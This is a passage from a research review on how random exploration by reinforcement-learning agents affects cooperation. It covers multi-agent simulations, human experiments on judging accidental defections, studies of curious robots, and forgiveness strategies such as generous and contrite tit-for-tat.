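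The exploration rate started high and fell to 1%. For the first hundred rounds or so, trustees tended to keep what they received, and trustors became less willing to hand over their point. Betrayal then earned trustees little, so they began to repay, and trustors gradually came to trust them. If the players learned slowly and gave enough weight to future rewards, trust and repayment became the usual outcome. Trustors had learned to hand over their point after a repayment and keep it after a betrayal.

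In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues found that as they raised the final exploration rate, the share of play that was both trusting and trustworthy fell steadily. They argue that once both players have found good policies, exploration amounts to what game theorists call "trembling hands", or accidental slips. Retaliation explains part of the decline, since a trustee who randomly betrays the trustor once loses the next investment. But random actions also lower the share directly. At a 10% exploration rate, a trustor and trustee who would otherwise always trust and repay do both in only 90% of rounds. The appendix does not separate the two effects. Zheng and colleagues also blame "misunderstandings", but trustors in the model have no beliefs about the trustee's intentions.

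### Choosing partners by their last action

In a simulation by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents chose partners based on each candidate's last action. After about 15,000 episodes of training, most games ended in mutual cooperation, while agents paired at random learned to defect. The most common strategy among the cooperating agents was tit-for-tat, which made them prone to an error similar to misreading intent.

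Suppose a normally cooperative agent defects at random. The next tit-for-tat agent that plays with it defects in return. Other agents see only that the tit-for-tat agent's last action was a defection, so they choose it less often. One agent's exploration has damaged the reputation of another that was enforcing cooperation. Unconditional cooperators never retaliate, so they avoid this penalty, and they earned the most. Anastassacos and colleagues don't say how much of the penalty comes from retaliating against random defections and how much from punishing habitual defectors.

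Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* how much agents need to see of one another for this kind of cooperation to work. Each of their 30 Q-learners remembered the last action it had seen from every other agent. When agents could learn about others only by playing with them, they mostly stayed with the same few partners, and exploitation became the most common outcome. The researchers then added one randomly chosen observer to each game, who remembered what both players did. Mutual cooperation rose above 90%, and the average number of different partners an agent chose per episode rose from 1.5 to 4.26. With 50 agents and one observer per game, mutual cooperation was about 85%, and adding a second observer brought it back above 90%.

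Observers also remember the actions an agent takes at random to explore. If agents met at random in a population of 30, each would see a particular other agent act about once every seven rounds. A single exploratory defection could therefore be an observer's only record of that agent for several rounds.

Leung and colleagues also varied the exploration rate:

| Exploration rate | Learning | Mutual cooperation |
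|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Cooperation begins to grow after about 25,000 episodes | Slower to develop |
| 1% | Cooperation begins to grow after about 12,500 episodes | Over 90% |
| 5% | Faster than at 1% | Under 80% |

Random actions alone explain only a small part of the loss at 5% exploration. Two agents that always preferred to cooperate would both do so in 99% of games at 1% exploration and 95% at 5%. Retaliation is an obvious candidate for the rest, since many of the agents play tit-for-tat and treat a random defection like any other.

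Leung and colleagues instead attribute the loss to what agents learn from exploring. At the higher rate, more agents learned to cooperate unconditionally, which left the population less able to resist defectors. The researchers identified the agents' final strategies from their value estimates rather than their actions, so random trials did not distort the count. But they did not run a version in which agents ignored exploratory actions, so retaliation against random trials may still account for some of the loss.

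### A forced price cut

Experiments with pricing algorithms test retaliation more directly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market while their exploration declined toward zero. The algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price once. Its rival cut its price too, and a price war followed before prices recovered.

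The forced price cut resembles a slip, because the algorithm had not chosen it. The rival algorithm could not distinguish it from a deliberate cut, and retaliated. To an economist, this looks like a cartel punishing a member that cheated.

Abada and Lambin later questioned this interpretation. As summarised by Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, they trace the cooperative pricing to the way exploration fades out during training, and argue that the apparent rewards and punishments may be artefacts of the learning process. If so, the rival's price cut is not a learned punishment, let alone a judgment about motives. The test is also weak evidence about algorithms that never stop exploring, because their rivals would regularly see random price cuts and could learn how to respond to them.

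### One network for 900 agents

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) studies 900 agents that all use the same neural network. Engineers often share networks because it reduces the computation needed to train large populations. The agents sit on a 30-by-30 grid, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent's input to the network is its own last action and those of its neighbours.

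The agents explored by softmax at a temperature that fell steadily over 95,000 rounds of training. Weng and Lee then switched off learning, set the temperature to 0.1 in every run, and measured cooperation over another 5,000 rounds. Because all the agents explored at the same low temperature in this test, any difference between runs comes from what exploration did to the network during training.

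Cooperation fell as the training temperature rose, and it fell furthest when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. The network's estimates stayed stable, but the gap between its values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. At the test temperature of 0.1, an agent takes its higher-valued action 95% of the time if the gap is 0.3, but only 62% if it is 0.05.

Weng and Lee attribute this to the network learning from experiences that it cannot distinguish. Four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation at one stage of training and a temporary coincidence at another. The network receives the same input in both cases, and each agent's random actions add to the conflicting experiences that all 900 agents learn from.

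They tested this by giving the network more information. Adding the current temperature as an input raised cooperation a little at low and moderate exploration but lowered it at high exploration. Adding how far training had progressed helped only within a narrow range. With both inputs, cooperation held steady and even rose slightly as exploration increased.

This result is the best evidence here that agents cope better with exploration when they have information about it, but it is hard to interpret. The temperature followed a fixed schedule in each run, so the two signals carry much of the same information. The improvement may depend as much on how the network processes the two inputs as on the information they add. The temperature signal also failed on its own, which suggests that knowing how often others explore may not be enough, although Mahadew and Shock's agent benefited from knowing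 the noise rate.

Weng and Lee also tried splitting the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network. Cooperation no longer became steadily more fragile as exploration rose, but it was much lower to begin with. To compare the two designs, they had to define collapse as cooperation below 15% for the separate networks and below 55% for the shared one. The comparison supports their view that sharing makes the network more sensitive to exploration, but it doesn't show that splitting the network is a good remedy.

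### How exploration can rescue cooperation

Exploration can also break a habit of defection. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that random trials by other agents help a lone cooperator among defectors, but harm cooperators when everyone already cooperates. When the researchers set the exploration rate too low, their agents never reached a cooperative outcome, even with twice as many episodes.

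Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of escape mathematically in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. In a stochastic game, players' actions can change the situation they face next. In this one, two agents begin in a good state, where an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and the other gains 5. If either defects, they move to a bad state, where both earn nothing and have a 5% chance each round of returning to the good state.

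The agents explore by favouring more random behavior, with a strength η. If z is the logarithm of an agent's odds of cooperating in the good state, and D is the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting, then learning follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=D-\eta z .$$

The second term pulls the agent back towards even odds, so a preference lasts only if the difference in value keeps supporting it. An old advantage can influence an agent's behavior indefinitely if the agent doesn't explore, but exploration makes that influence fade over a time of about 1/η.

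Solving the equation at a discount factor of 0.9, for four strengths that Geng and colleagues examined, gives these stable rates of cooperation in the good state:

| Exploration strength η | Where the agents settle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 13% or nearly 100%, depending on where they start |
| 1.5 | Nearly 100% from any starting point |
| 3 | About 52% or nearly 100%, depending on where they start |
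| 5.5 | About 51% from any starting point |

When exploration is weak, two agents that start out defecting rarely cooperate at the same time, so they seldom learn the value of lasting mutual cooperation. At an exploration strength of 1.5, they cooperate at the same time often enough for both to learn that it is worthwhile. Even stronger exploration weakens the preference for cooperating as well, until the agents choose almost at random.

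The agents in this game respond only to the current state, so they don't retaliate against a particular partner. The punishment for any defection comes from the environment, which moves them to the bad state. An exploratory defection does the same damage as a deliberate one, but the other agent has no opportunity to infer anything about its partner from it.

### When a pair can recover from a trial

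Whether a trial causes lasting damage also depends on what the agents remember. An agent that remembers both its own last action and its partner's can learn win-stay, lose-shift, which tit-for-tat players with a shorter memory cannot learn. Suppose two cooperating agents both follow this rule and one defects at random. The defector scores well, so it defects again, while its partner scores badly and switches to defecting. After that one round of mutual defection, both have scored badly, so they switch back to cooperating.

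In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2022) studied pairs of learners with this memory. When both learners use the same strategy, only three strategies can be stable: constant defection, win-stay-lose-shift, and grim trigger, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Under grim trigger, one random defection ends cooperation until both players happen to cooperate in the same round. Win-stay-lose-shift is therefore the only one that keeps cooperation going while agents explore.

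To find out how often learners reach win-stay, lose-shift, Barfuss and Meylahn first removed chance from learning by having agents always make the average update for their situation. At most 40–50% of starting points led to that strategy. When the agents learned from limited samples of actual play, the share rose to over 80%. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that random fluctuations in the estimates push learners out of the two less cooperative strategies more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift.

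The fluctuations come from learning from limited samples, and cooperation still required a low exploration rate, so this is not an argument for exploring more. In the version without chance, more than half of the starting points led to constant defection once either the exploration rate or the learning rate went above about 10%.

Meylahn and Schäfer extended this work to learners that never stop exploring. Such learners don't settle on one strategy for good, so the question becomes how much of their time they spend cooperating. A learner changes strategy when random results reverse the order of its value estimates in some situation. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore judge each strategy by its weakest preference, meaning the smallest gap between the values of the two actions. By this measure, win-stay, lose-shift is more secure than constant defection if the discount factor δ satisfies

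$$\delta>\frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\left[2(R-P)-\varepsilon(R+T-P-S)\right]} .$$

T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.

The next table applies both papers' conditions to one of the games that Barfuss and Meylahn used, where T, R, P and S are 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2. (The two papers use slightly different learning algorithms.)

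| Exploration rate | Discount factor needed for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable | Discount factor needed for it to be more secure than constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.73 | Impossible |
| 30% | 0.93 | Impossible |

More exploration makes both conditions harder to meet, so exploration works against cooperation in these games. The payoffs also matter. With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula requires an impossible discount factor of at least 1.5, even with almost no exploration. Leung and colleagues' payoffs, which use 4 in place of 5, also fail the test at any exploration rate. Their agents cooperate instead because defectors lose partners.

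Meylahn and Schäfer checked their formula against simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with ten starting points each and 200 million rounds per run. The formula predicted very well whether mutual defection would take up most of the time, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. It predicted mutual cooperation less well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7, partly because in many pairs one player exploited the other some of the time. The simulations show that learners can avoid constant defection without ever giving up exploration, which answers part of the criticism of the pricing experiments.

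### Trying out a whole strategy

In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents explore by adopting a new strategy rather than by taking a single unusual action. Before each game, an agent can signal that it intends to cooperate. The signal has no direct effect on payoffs and doesn't commit the agent to cooperating. A strategy specifies whether to signal, how to act if the other agent signals, and how to act if it doesn't, so there are eight possible strategies. The 2,500 agents usually update by copying neighbours that earn more. With a small probability, an agent instead picks one of the eight strategies at random.

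On grids and two other kinds of network where agents have about four neighbours each, average cooperation peaked when this probability was around 0.001. Song and colleagues illustrate the reason with populations that begin with everyone defecting:

- At 0.00001, the population stays stuck in defection.
- At 0.001, some agents try signalling and cooperating only with others that signal. Their neighbours copy them, and they form clusters that keep defectors out. Unconditional cooperators spread inside the clusters, followed by agents that exploit them. Defection then returns and the cycle starts again.
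- At 0.01 and above, random changes break up the clusters before they can grow.

The benefit depends on this local structure. When every agent could interact with every other, exploration barely helped. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, cooperation was already high and exploration reduced it. Exploration also had little effect when defection was too tempting or when the penalty for using conditional strategies was too high.

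An agent that explores in this model keeps its new strategy until it copies a neighbour or explores again. An observer that took the agent's first unusual action as a sign of a lasting change would therefore often be right. Song and colleagues' result is thus a poor guide to how a population would respond to one-off random actions by agents whose strategies stay the same.

### Why the results differ

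These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Exploration tends to help agents that start out defecting, if cooperation would sustain itself once established, and to harm agents that already cooperate. A single run can go through both stages, which explains why Leung and colleagues' agents began cooperating sooner at 5% exploration than at 1%, but ended up cooperating less.

The best exploration rate in one model can't be applied directly to another. Leung and colleagues' 1% is the chance of acting at random in a single game, while Song and colleagues' 0.001 is the chance of replacing an entire strategy. Weng and Lee's temperatures and Geng and colleagues' strengths depend on the size of the payoffs, so doubling every payoff would halve their effect. In most of the studies, too much exploration undermines cooperation.

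What agents can see and remember determines how the effects of an exploratory action spread. In the trust game, a trustee that explores can lose the next investment. When agents choose their partners, the action can influence an agent's next partner and harm the reputation of any agent that retaliates. When agents share a network, it can affect agents across the grid that never met the explorer.

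In many other studies, agents can't observe each other's trials. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, note that in most reinforcement-learning work on public goods games, where members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common pool, agents base their decisions only on their own past actions. These agents may earn less because another agent explored, but they can't misread that exploration as a sign of the other agent's character.

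### How much of the harm comes from misreading

To isolate the effect of misread intent, an experiment would have to keep the amount of exploration the same and change only whether partners can recognise a random trial. None of the simulations in this section does this. Raising the exploration rate in them changes how often agents defect, what everyone learns and how often partners retaliate, all at once.

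The tit-for-tat agents in Anastassacos and colleagues' simulation are the closest case, because other agents avoid them for a defection that was only a response. Avoiding them may still be a sensible rule if agents that have just defected are worse partners on average, even though it is unfair to the ones that were retaliating. The forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' study shows a rival responding to an action that nobody intended, but the study had no comparison in which the rival had information that the cut was forced.

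The simulations give good evidence that exploration can damage cooperation, but almost none about how much of that damage would disappear if partners knew which actions were exploratory. Mahadew and Shock came closer to testing this when they compared hidden-intention and face-value agents, but they tested execution noise rather than exploration.

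## How do people read exploration by other people and by machines?

Economists have run almost exactly the experiment that the simulations lacked, one that changes only what partners can see. They studied people's slips rather than a learning agent's exploratory trials.

### Giving a partner the benefit of the doubt

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play the iterated prisoner's dilemma for money in a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing. In the main treatments, the software flipped each player's chosen move with probability 1 in 8. Players learned when it had flipped their own move but not their partner's, so any defection they saw could be the partner's choice or a software flip.

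People were lenient toward their partners in noisy games, where a defection could be accidental. When the payoffs could support cooperation, they cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection. In comparable games without noise, where every defection was deliberate, they did so in only 13–42%.

This leniency roughly fits Bayes' rule. In the game with the largest gains from cooperation, an estimated 23% of players always defected, according to a later analysis. If the others all meant to cooperate, a defection in the first round is deliberate about two times in three. If the partner has cooperated even once before, a defection is accidental about three times in four. Players took 1.3 seconds on average to choose a move, so presumably few of them calculated these odds.

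Leniency did not fully protect cooperation from noise. With the same payoffs, people cooperated 78% of the time without noise, 82% when the software flipped one move in sixteen, and 59% when it flipped one in eight. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and it succeeded.

### Showing people what their partner meant

In a follow-up, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, showed players both the move their partner had chosen and the move the software had carried out. The table gives the share of cooperative moves in the last four games of each session:

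| Benefit of cooperating, relative to its cost | Slips, choices hidden | Slips, choices shown | No slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| 1.5 times | 32% | 60% | 49% |

In the first row, slips lowered cooperation by 19 points, and showing people the choices restored 16 of them. Most of the drop therefore came from partners being unable to tell a slip from a choice. In the second row, cooperation ended up higher than in the game without slips, but this may be chance, because each of the two figures comes from only two sessions.

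When a partner's chosen move differed from the one carried out, 82% of replies matched the chosen move. Players also relied less on strategies based on several previous rounds. Rand and colleagues suggest that many of the longer-memory strategies in the earlier experiment were attempts to work out what the partner meant.

In the game with the smaller benefit, about 15% of people still used a strategy that treated an accidental defection as a real one, although they could see that it was an accident. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked earning less than their partner, or may have worried that the partner, expecting to be misunderstood, would defect next. In the game with the larger benefit, about 19% made the opposite error and forgave partners who had tried to defect and failed.

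These results apply well to random trials but poorly to deliberate experiments. A partner who could see the random draw would know that the learner had no plan to defect. But an agent that defects to find out what happens did choose to defect, so showing its choice would confirm the partner's suspicion.

People also seldom see a partner's choices directly and must rely on what the partner says. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let players announce their intended move in the same kind of noisy game. Most messages were honest, though most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high and reduced it when the returns were lower.

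### Punishing an accident but keeping the partner

People seem less understanding when they reward or punish someone after a single encounter. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by rolling one of three dice. One die usually produced a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but any die could produce any of the three. The choice of die showed the player's intention, and the roll added luck. By Rand and colleagues' count, 37% of the people responding with rewards or punishments considered only the split, 47% considered both the split and the die, and nobody considered only the die.

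Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, used a simpler version to test whether the kind of response matters. The roller divided $4 by rolling one of two dice. The fair die split the money evenly two times in three and otherwise gave it all to the roller, and the selfish die reversed those odds. One group of 31 responders could add up to $2 to the roller's payoff or take up to $2 away. Another group of 31 could keep the same roller for a second round or switch to a new one.

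| | Responded to the choice of die | Responded to the split |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewarding or punishing** | 14 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| **Staying or switching** | 24 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

Martin and Cushman explain the difference by the purpose of each response. Someone choosing a partner needs to predict what that partner will do next, and the partner's choice of die predicts this better than the result of the roll. Punishment, on their account, evolved to teach, and punishing an accident can still teach someone to be more careful. They concede that this lesson makes no sense in the game, since a roller who took the fair die had already done the kindest thing available, and they think people feel the impulse to punish here even though it can't serve its purpose.

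The same distinction may explain why people followed intentions so closely in the repeated game, where each player had to predict how a partner would act in the next round.

An epsilon-greedy learner that prefers to cooperate is like a roller who takes the fair die. If people treated it the same way, they would keep dealing with it after a random defection but might still punish it. Prompt punishment might teach a learning program something, but it would not stop the random draws. The samples are small, and 12 of the 31 people who could reward or punish each gave the same response in every case, most of them the full reward, which cost them nothing.

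### Why one lie counts for more than one failure

Responders in the dice games knew how the dice worked, but observers usually have to decide what sort of act they have seen. Psychologists have found that this decision matters a great deal. In 1979 Reeder and Brewer proposed that people hold different assumptions about different traits. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) explains the theory clearly.

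When people judge honesty or loyalty, they give more weight to bad acts than to good ones. They assume that a dishonest person will often behave honestly, because honesty is often useful, but that an honest person will hardly ever cheat. One dishonest act is therefore enough for them to consider someone dishonest, and they give little weight to the circumstances. When they judge ability, they give more weight to good performances. Only a skilled player can slam-dunk a basketball, but skilled players also miss, so a miss is weak evidence that a player lacks skill.

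The pattern follows from Bayes' rule if we accept the assumptions. Suppose honest people cheat 1% of the time and dishonest people 30%. One act of cheating multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 30, while one honest act lowers them by less than a third. Similarly, suppose a skilled player makes 70% of attempted dunks and an unskilled one 2%. One successful dunk multiplies the odds of skill by 35, while one miss cuts them only to about a third of what they were.

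Reeder and Brewer put traits such as friendliness in a separate class. A rude remark might come from a bad mood or provocation, so observers consider the situation and wait for more examples before judging the person.

The junk file in the file swap could fall into any of these classes. A partner who takes it for a program fault loses a little confidence in the program's competence. One who takes it for an unfriendly gesture may wait and see. But one who takes it for cheating will treat it as close to proof, much as the observers in the reputation models treated a departure by a commitment type.

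A charge of dishonesty also affects other judgments of a person. *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,418 people, in which immoral behavior lowered judgments of a person's ability more than incompetent behavior lowered judgments of their morality. The gap was wider for extreme acts than for moderate ones. According to the paper, the gap arose partly because people found immoral acts more threatening.

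Small lapses may do less harm than this suggests. Much of the research used extreme acts, but everyday behavior is mostly moderate, as Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues note in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (2017). They describe an earlier experiment in which bad acts outweighed good ones when the examples were extreme, such as causing an accident and driving off, but not when they were mild, such as pushing into a queue. In their own studies, participants thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. If people expect fair partners to lapse occasionally, one mild lapse should not change their minds much.

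Adams and Ybarra (2026), in *Separate and unequal*, found that people's inferences about a wrongdoer's character, and their willingness to cooperate with that person afterwards, also depended on the moral domain of the wrong. Responses to acts concerning equality and property differed from responses to other acts. Sending junk in exchange for a good file arguably concerns both.

### Looking at the temptation

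People may also judge someone who hasn't cheated for finding out what they would gain by it. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak argued this in *Cooperate without looking* (2015), using a game in which one player can check how large the temptation is before deciding whether to cooperate. The other player sees whether the first one checked, and can leave.

Suppose cooperation earns the first player 1 point a round and the relationship has a 90% chance of continuing each time, so it is worth 10 points in all. Cheating would bring 4 points in four rounds out of five and 20 points in the other. A player who never checks how much cheating would bring can expect an average of 7.2 points from it, which is less than the 10 at stake, and so does best to keep cooperating. A player who checks will cheat whenever it would bring 20 points.

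If the second player gains 1 point from a cooperative round and loses 10 from being cheated, it loses an average of 1.2 points a round with a partner who checks. It should therefore leave as soon as it sees the partner check, even if the partner then cooperates.

In one experiment in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand, 2016), people deciding whether to help someone could first find out exactly what helping would cost them. They were more likely to help without checking when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted people who had helped without checking more than those who had checked and then helped, and the first group did prove more trustworthy.

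This argument applies fairly strongly to learning agents. A learner that records the payoff from defecting has looked at the temptation, even if it defected at random, and it may defect again if the payoff was good. An observer who knows this has reason to be suspicious even if they correctly recognize the defection as exploration. That reason disappears if the learner already knows the payoffs, or if nothing it could discover would change how it treats its partner.

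### Do people dislike experiments as such?

People can also object to a trial when every option in it is acceptable. Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people for *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety precautions and can print it on their badges or hang it on posters. People generally found either policy appropriate for every patient. They were more likely to object when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to learn which worked better.

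Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that averages can create this effect even if nobody minds experiments. Suppose half the participants rate badges at 5 and posters at 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 4. If everyone rates the experiment as low as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 3.

Heck and colleagues responded to the averaging argument in 2020 by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. Many rated the experiment lower than either policy, which the argument can't explain.

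Even if the sceptics are right, exploring could still make a learner look bad. Their account implies that people judge an experiment by its worst option, so people would rate a program that tries junk files as they rate junk. But participants in the studies under dispute were judging institutions that experiment on patients or customers, which may raise concerns about consent that two programs swapping files would not.

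### A robot that checks the wrong box

For *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions* (2020), Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues showed videos of a small wheeled robot to 264 people recruited online. In each video, a person working at a table asks the robot to check one of eight boxes. The robot rolls over, tilts its head to look, and returns to report what the box contains. In most versions, it also checks something nobody asked about.

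The robot's detours come from a model of curiosity. The robot earns one reward for delivering the answer and another for looking into any box it hasn't seen, and each step reduces its total reward. If the delivery reward is much larger, the robot goes straight to the requested box. If the curiosity reward is larger, it looks into every box first. When the two are nearly equal, it makes a few short detours.

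Participants rated the robot on five-point scales after each video. The competence score combined six items: efficient, effective, focused, responsible, competent and intelligent. A separate score measured how curious the robot seemed.

In the first study, 72 people rated the robot's competence at 4.30 when it did only what the person asked. When it checked one extra box afterwards, the rating fell to 3.67. The rating was 3.46 when the extra box was farther away and 3.60 when the robot checked the extra box first, but the differences between the three detours were not significant. Viewers rated the robot as more curious for every detour (3.59 or more) than for the direct trip (3.10). They also liked the robot less and found it more intrusive when it took a detour.

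In their comments, viewers disagreed about why the robot took the detour, just as people might disagree about what caused a junk file. Some thought the detour was a malfunction and doubted whether the robot had reported the right box. Others saw a choice, and one wrote that the robot had "decided on its own" to check another box. A few approved of the detour, and one called the direct trip a missed opportunity.

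The second study, with another 72 people, tested whether viewers would rate the robot higher if its detour was useful. In one version, the extra box turned out to be the next one the person needed. The robot's competence rating rose from 3.56 to 3.79, still well below the 4.27 for the direct trip. The robot gave no sign that it had foreseen the need, and one viewer wondered whether it was a coincidence, so luck may have raised its rating. A detour to a trash can scored 3.82, but only 13 of the 72 viewers mentioned the can. The rest may not have noticed that the robot was checking it.

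The third study tested explanations on 120 people. In one version the robot went straight to the requested box. In the other four it took the same detour, and only its closing words changed:

| What the robot did | Competence | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the requested box | 4.36 | 2.80 |
| Made a detour and said nothing about it | 3.42 | 3.98 |
| Also reported what was in the extra box | 3.53 | 4.10 |
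| Said it had checked the box because it was curious | 3.58 | 4.42 |
| Said it had thought the contents would be useful to know | 3.76 | 4.23 |

The robot's report of the contents made no significant difference. Saying that it was curious helped slightly compared with silence, but no more than reporting the contents did. Citing usefulness worked best, recovering 0.34 of the 0.94 points lost relative to the direct trip. None of the explanations significantly changed how much people liked the robot, though they found it less intrusive when it cited usefulness than when it cited curiosity.

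One detour lowered the robot's competence score by between half a point and a full point, even though the robot found the right box and reported its contents. This seems to conflict with the theory that one failure is weak evidence about ability. But viewers may have been describing a wasteful trip more than inferring a lack of ability, since efficiency, effectiveness and focus contributed most to the score and intelligence contributed least. Participants also saw every version in their study, including the direct one, which made the waste easy to notice.

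Walker and colleagues did not ask participants whether the robot seemed honest, so their study can't show whether people read an unrequested action as a sign of bad character, which is the more damaging inference in research on how people judge each other. The participants were also onlookers, who lost nothing by the detour and had no further dealings with the robot.

### Curiosity on duty and in company

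In a follow-up study, *The Case of the Curious Robot* (Weatherwax, 2021), a professional animator designed four levels of curious behavior for a robot. As the level rose, people rated the robot higher as a thinker but lower as a worker and as a social agent. The latter two ratings fell most when people believed the robot was on duty. In a second experiment, Weatherwax told participants to expect a "curious", a "learning" or an "autonomous" robot. The word affected how well the same behavior met their expectations.

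The ratings on duty support a simple interpretation of the box-checking results: people object when a robot explores during time they meant for something else. Exploring in its spare time doesn't use any of that time.

In *Investigating LLM-Driven Curiosity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Belardinelli and colleagues (2025) had twenty participants each make a mushroom pizza or a gin and tonic twice, working in person with a two-armed robot controlled by a language model. In one round, the model's instructions gave the robot "the curiosity of a little child". The robot asked about people's preferences, poked a bottle to see whether it was empty, and shook a closed container to hear what was inside. In the other round, the robot was meant to be equally capable and helpful but not curious.

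Participants found the curious robot more human-like, inquisitive and autonomous than the other robot. They also preferred working with it, even though the task took longer, at an average of 9 minutes 55 seconds compared with 6 minutes 39 seconds. Their ratings of the robots' usability and the effort the task took did not differ significantly overall.

The warmer reception was probably due in large part to what the robot explored. Its instructions made the person's wishes the first priority and limited its questions to the task, and it usually needed to know what was in the closed container to finish the pizza or the drink. It also told people what it was doing as it acted. The robot in the videos looked into a box unrelated to the request, and explained itself afterwards or not at all. The participants also differed, since Leusmann and colleagues sought people who were comfortable with technology,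 and 13 of the 20 had worked with robots before.

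## Which rules let observers forgive exploration without inviting abuse?

A program can follow a fixed rule to be lenient without calculating any odds, like the people in the noisy laboratory games. But if the rule is too lenient, a partner can defect on purpose, pass the defection off as exploration and keep the gain.

### How one slip turns into a feud

Two tit-for-tat players can't recover from a slip unless one of them slips again. Suppose both programs in the file swap play tit-for-tat, and program A sends junk by accident on the second night:

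| Night | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program A** | good | junk (slip) | good | junk | good |
| **Program B** | good | good | junk | good | junk |

Each program copies the other's last file, so they take turns sending junk and average 2.5 points a night instead of 3. Suppose another slip happens during this alternation. If the program that was due to send junk sends a good file, cooperation resumes. If the program that was due to send a good file sends junk, both programs keep sending junk and earn 1 point a night until somebody slips again. The two kinds of slip are equally likely. In the long run, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its nights cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection:

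$$\tfrac14\times 3+\tfrac12\times 2.5+\tfrac14\times 1=2.25$$

Two programs that tossed coins would average the same. Making slips rarer only delays the decline. With slips in 1% of moves, the expected score falls to about 2.38 points by the hundredth night. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even when the level of noise is arbitrarily low.

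Tit-for-tat can still do well against a mixture of other strategies. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, describe how researchers added errors to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments. Tit-for-tat still won the first tournament when players misread 1% of moves, but it came sixth out of 21 in the second when they misread 10%.

### Forgiving at random

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity to tit-for-tat. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after the other defects. If both players use g = 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives.

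To find the highest safe value of g, consider a partner that defects once on purpose and then goes back to cooperating. It earns 5 instead of 3 in the first round, a gain of 2. In the next round it earns 3 if the generous player forgives it and 0 otherwise, so it loses 3(1 − g) on average. The defection doesn't pay as long as

$$2\le 3(1-g),\quad\text{which means}\quad g\le\tfrac13 .$$

When g is 1/3, the cheat gains 2 points now and loses an average of 2 in the next round. With any more forgiveness, it profits by defecting every other round. If g were 1/2, for example, it would average 3.25 points a round. Constant defection earns 1 + 4g a round, so it beats cooperation only when g is above 1/2.

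The highest safe rate is lower if the relationship may end before the punishment arrives. If the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each round, the limit is about 26%. Slips also lower the limit, because they weaken the link between what a partner chooses and how the generous player responds. The limit is about 29% if each player slips in 5% of moves, and about 23% if each slips in 10%.

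These limits apply to partners that take the next round into account. The simplified learner in the first section counted only the immediate payoff, so it could learn to defect no matter how rarely its partner forgave.

A generous player with a g of 1/3 loses a third of a point per round against a constant defector, compared with defecting every time. It also loses points when a partner explores honestly. If a cooperative partner tries defecting once, the generous player loses 3 points and recovers only 1.33 on average by retaliating, while the explorer breaks even, just as a cheat would.

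Random forgiveness is harder to exploit than predictable forgiveness. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner can defect every other round without punishment and average 4 points a round. Au and Nau note that the program TESTER, which may defect every other move, beat tit-for-two-tats in Axelrod's second tournament.

### Accepting one punishment

Contrite tit-for-tat makes a player that defects by mistake responsible for ending the retaliation that follows. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives each player a good or bad standing. A player loses its good standing if it defects when the rule required it to cooperate, and regains it by cooperating once. Players defect only when they are in good standing and their partner is not.

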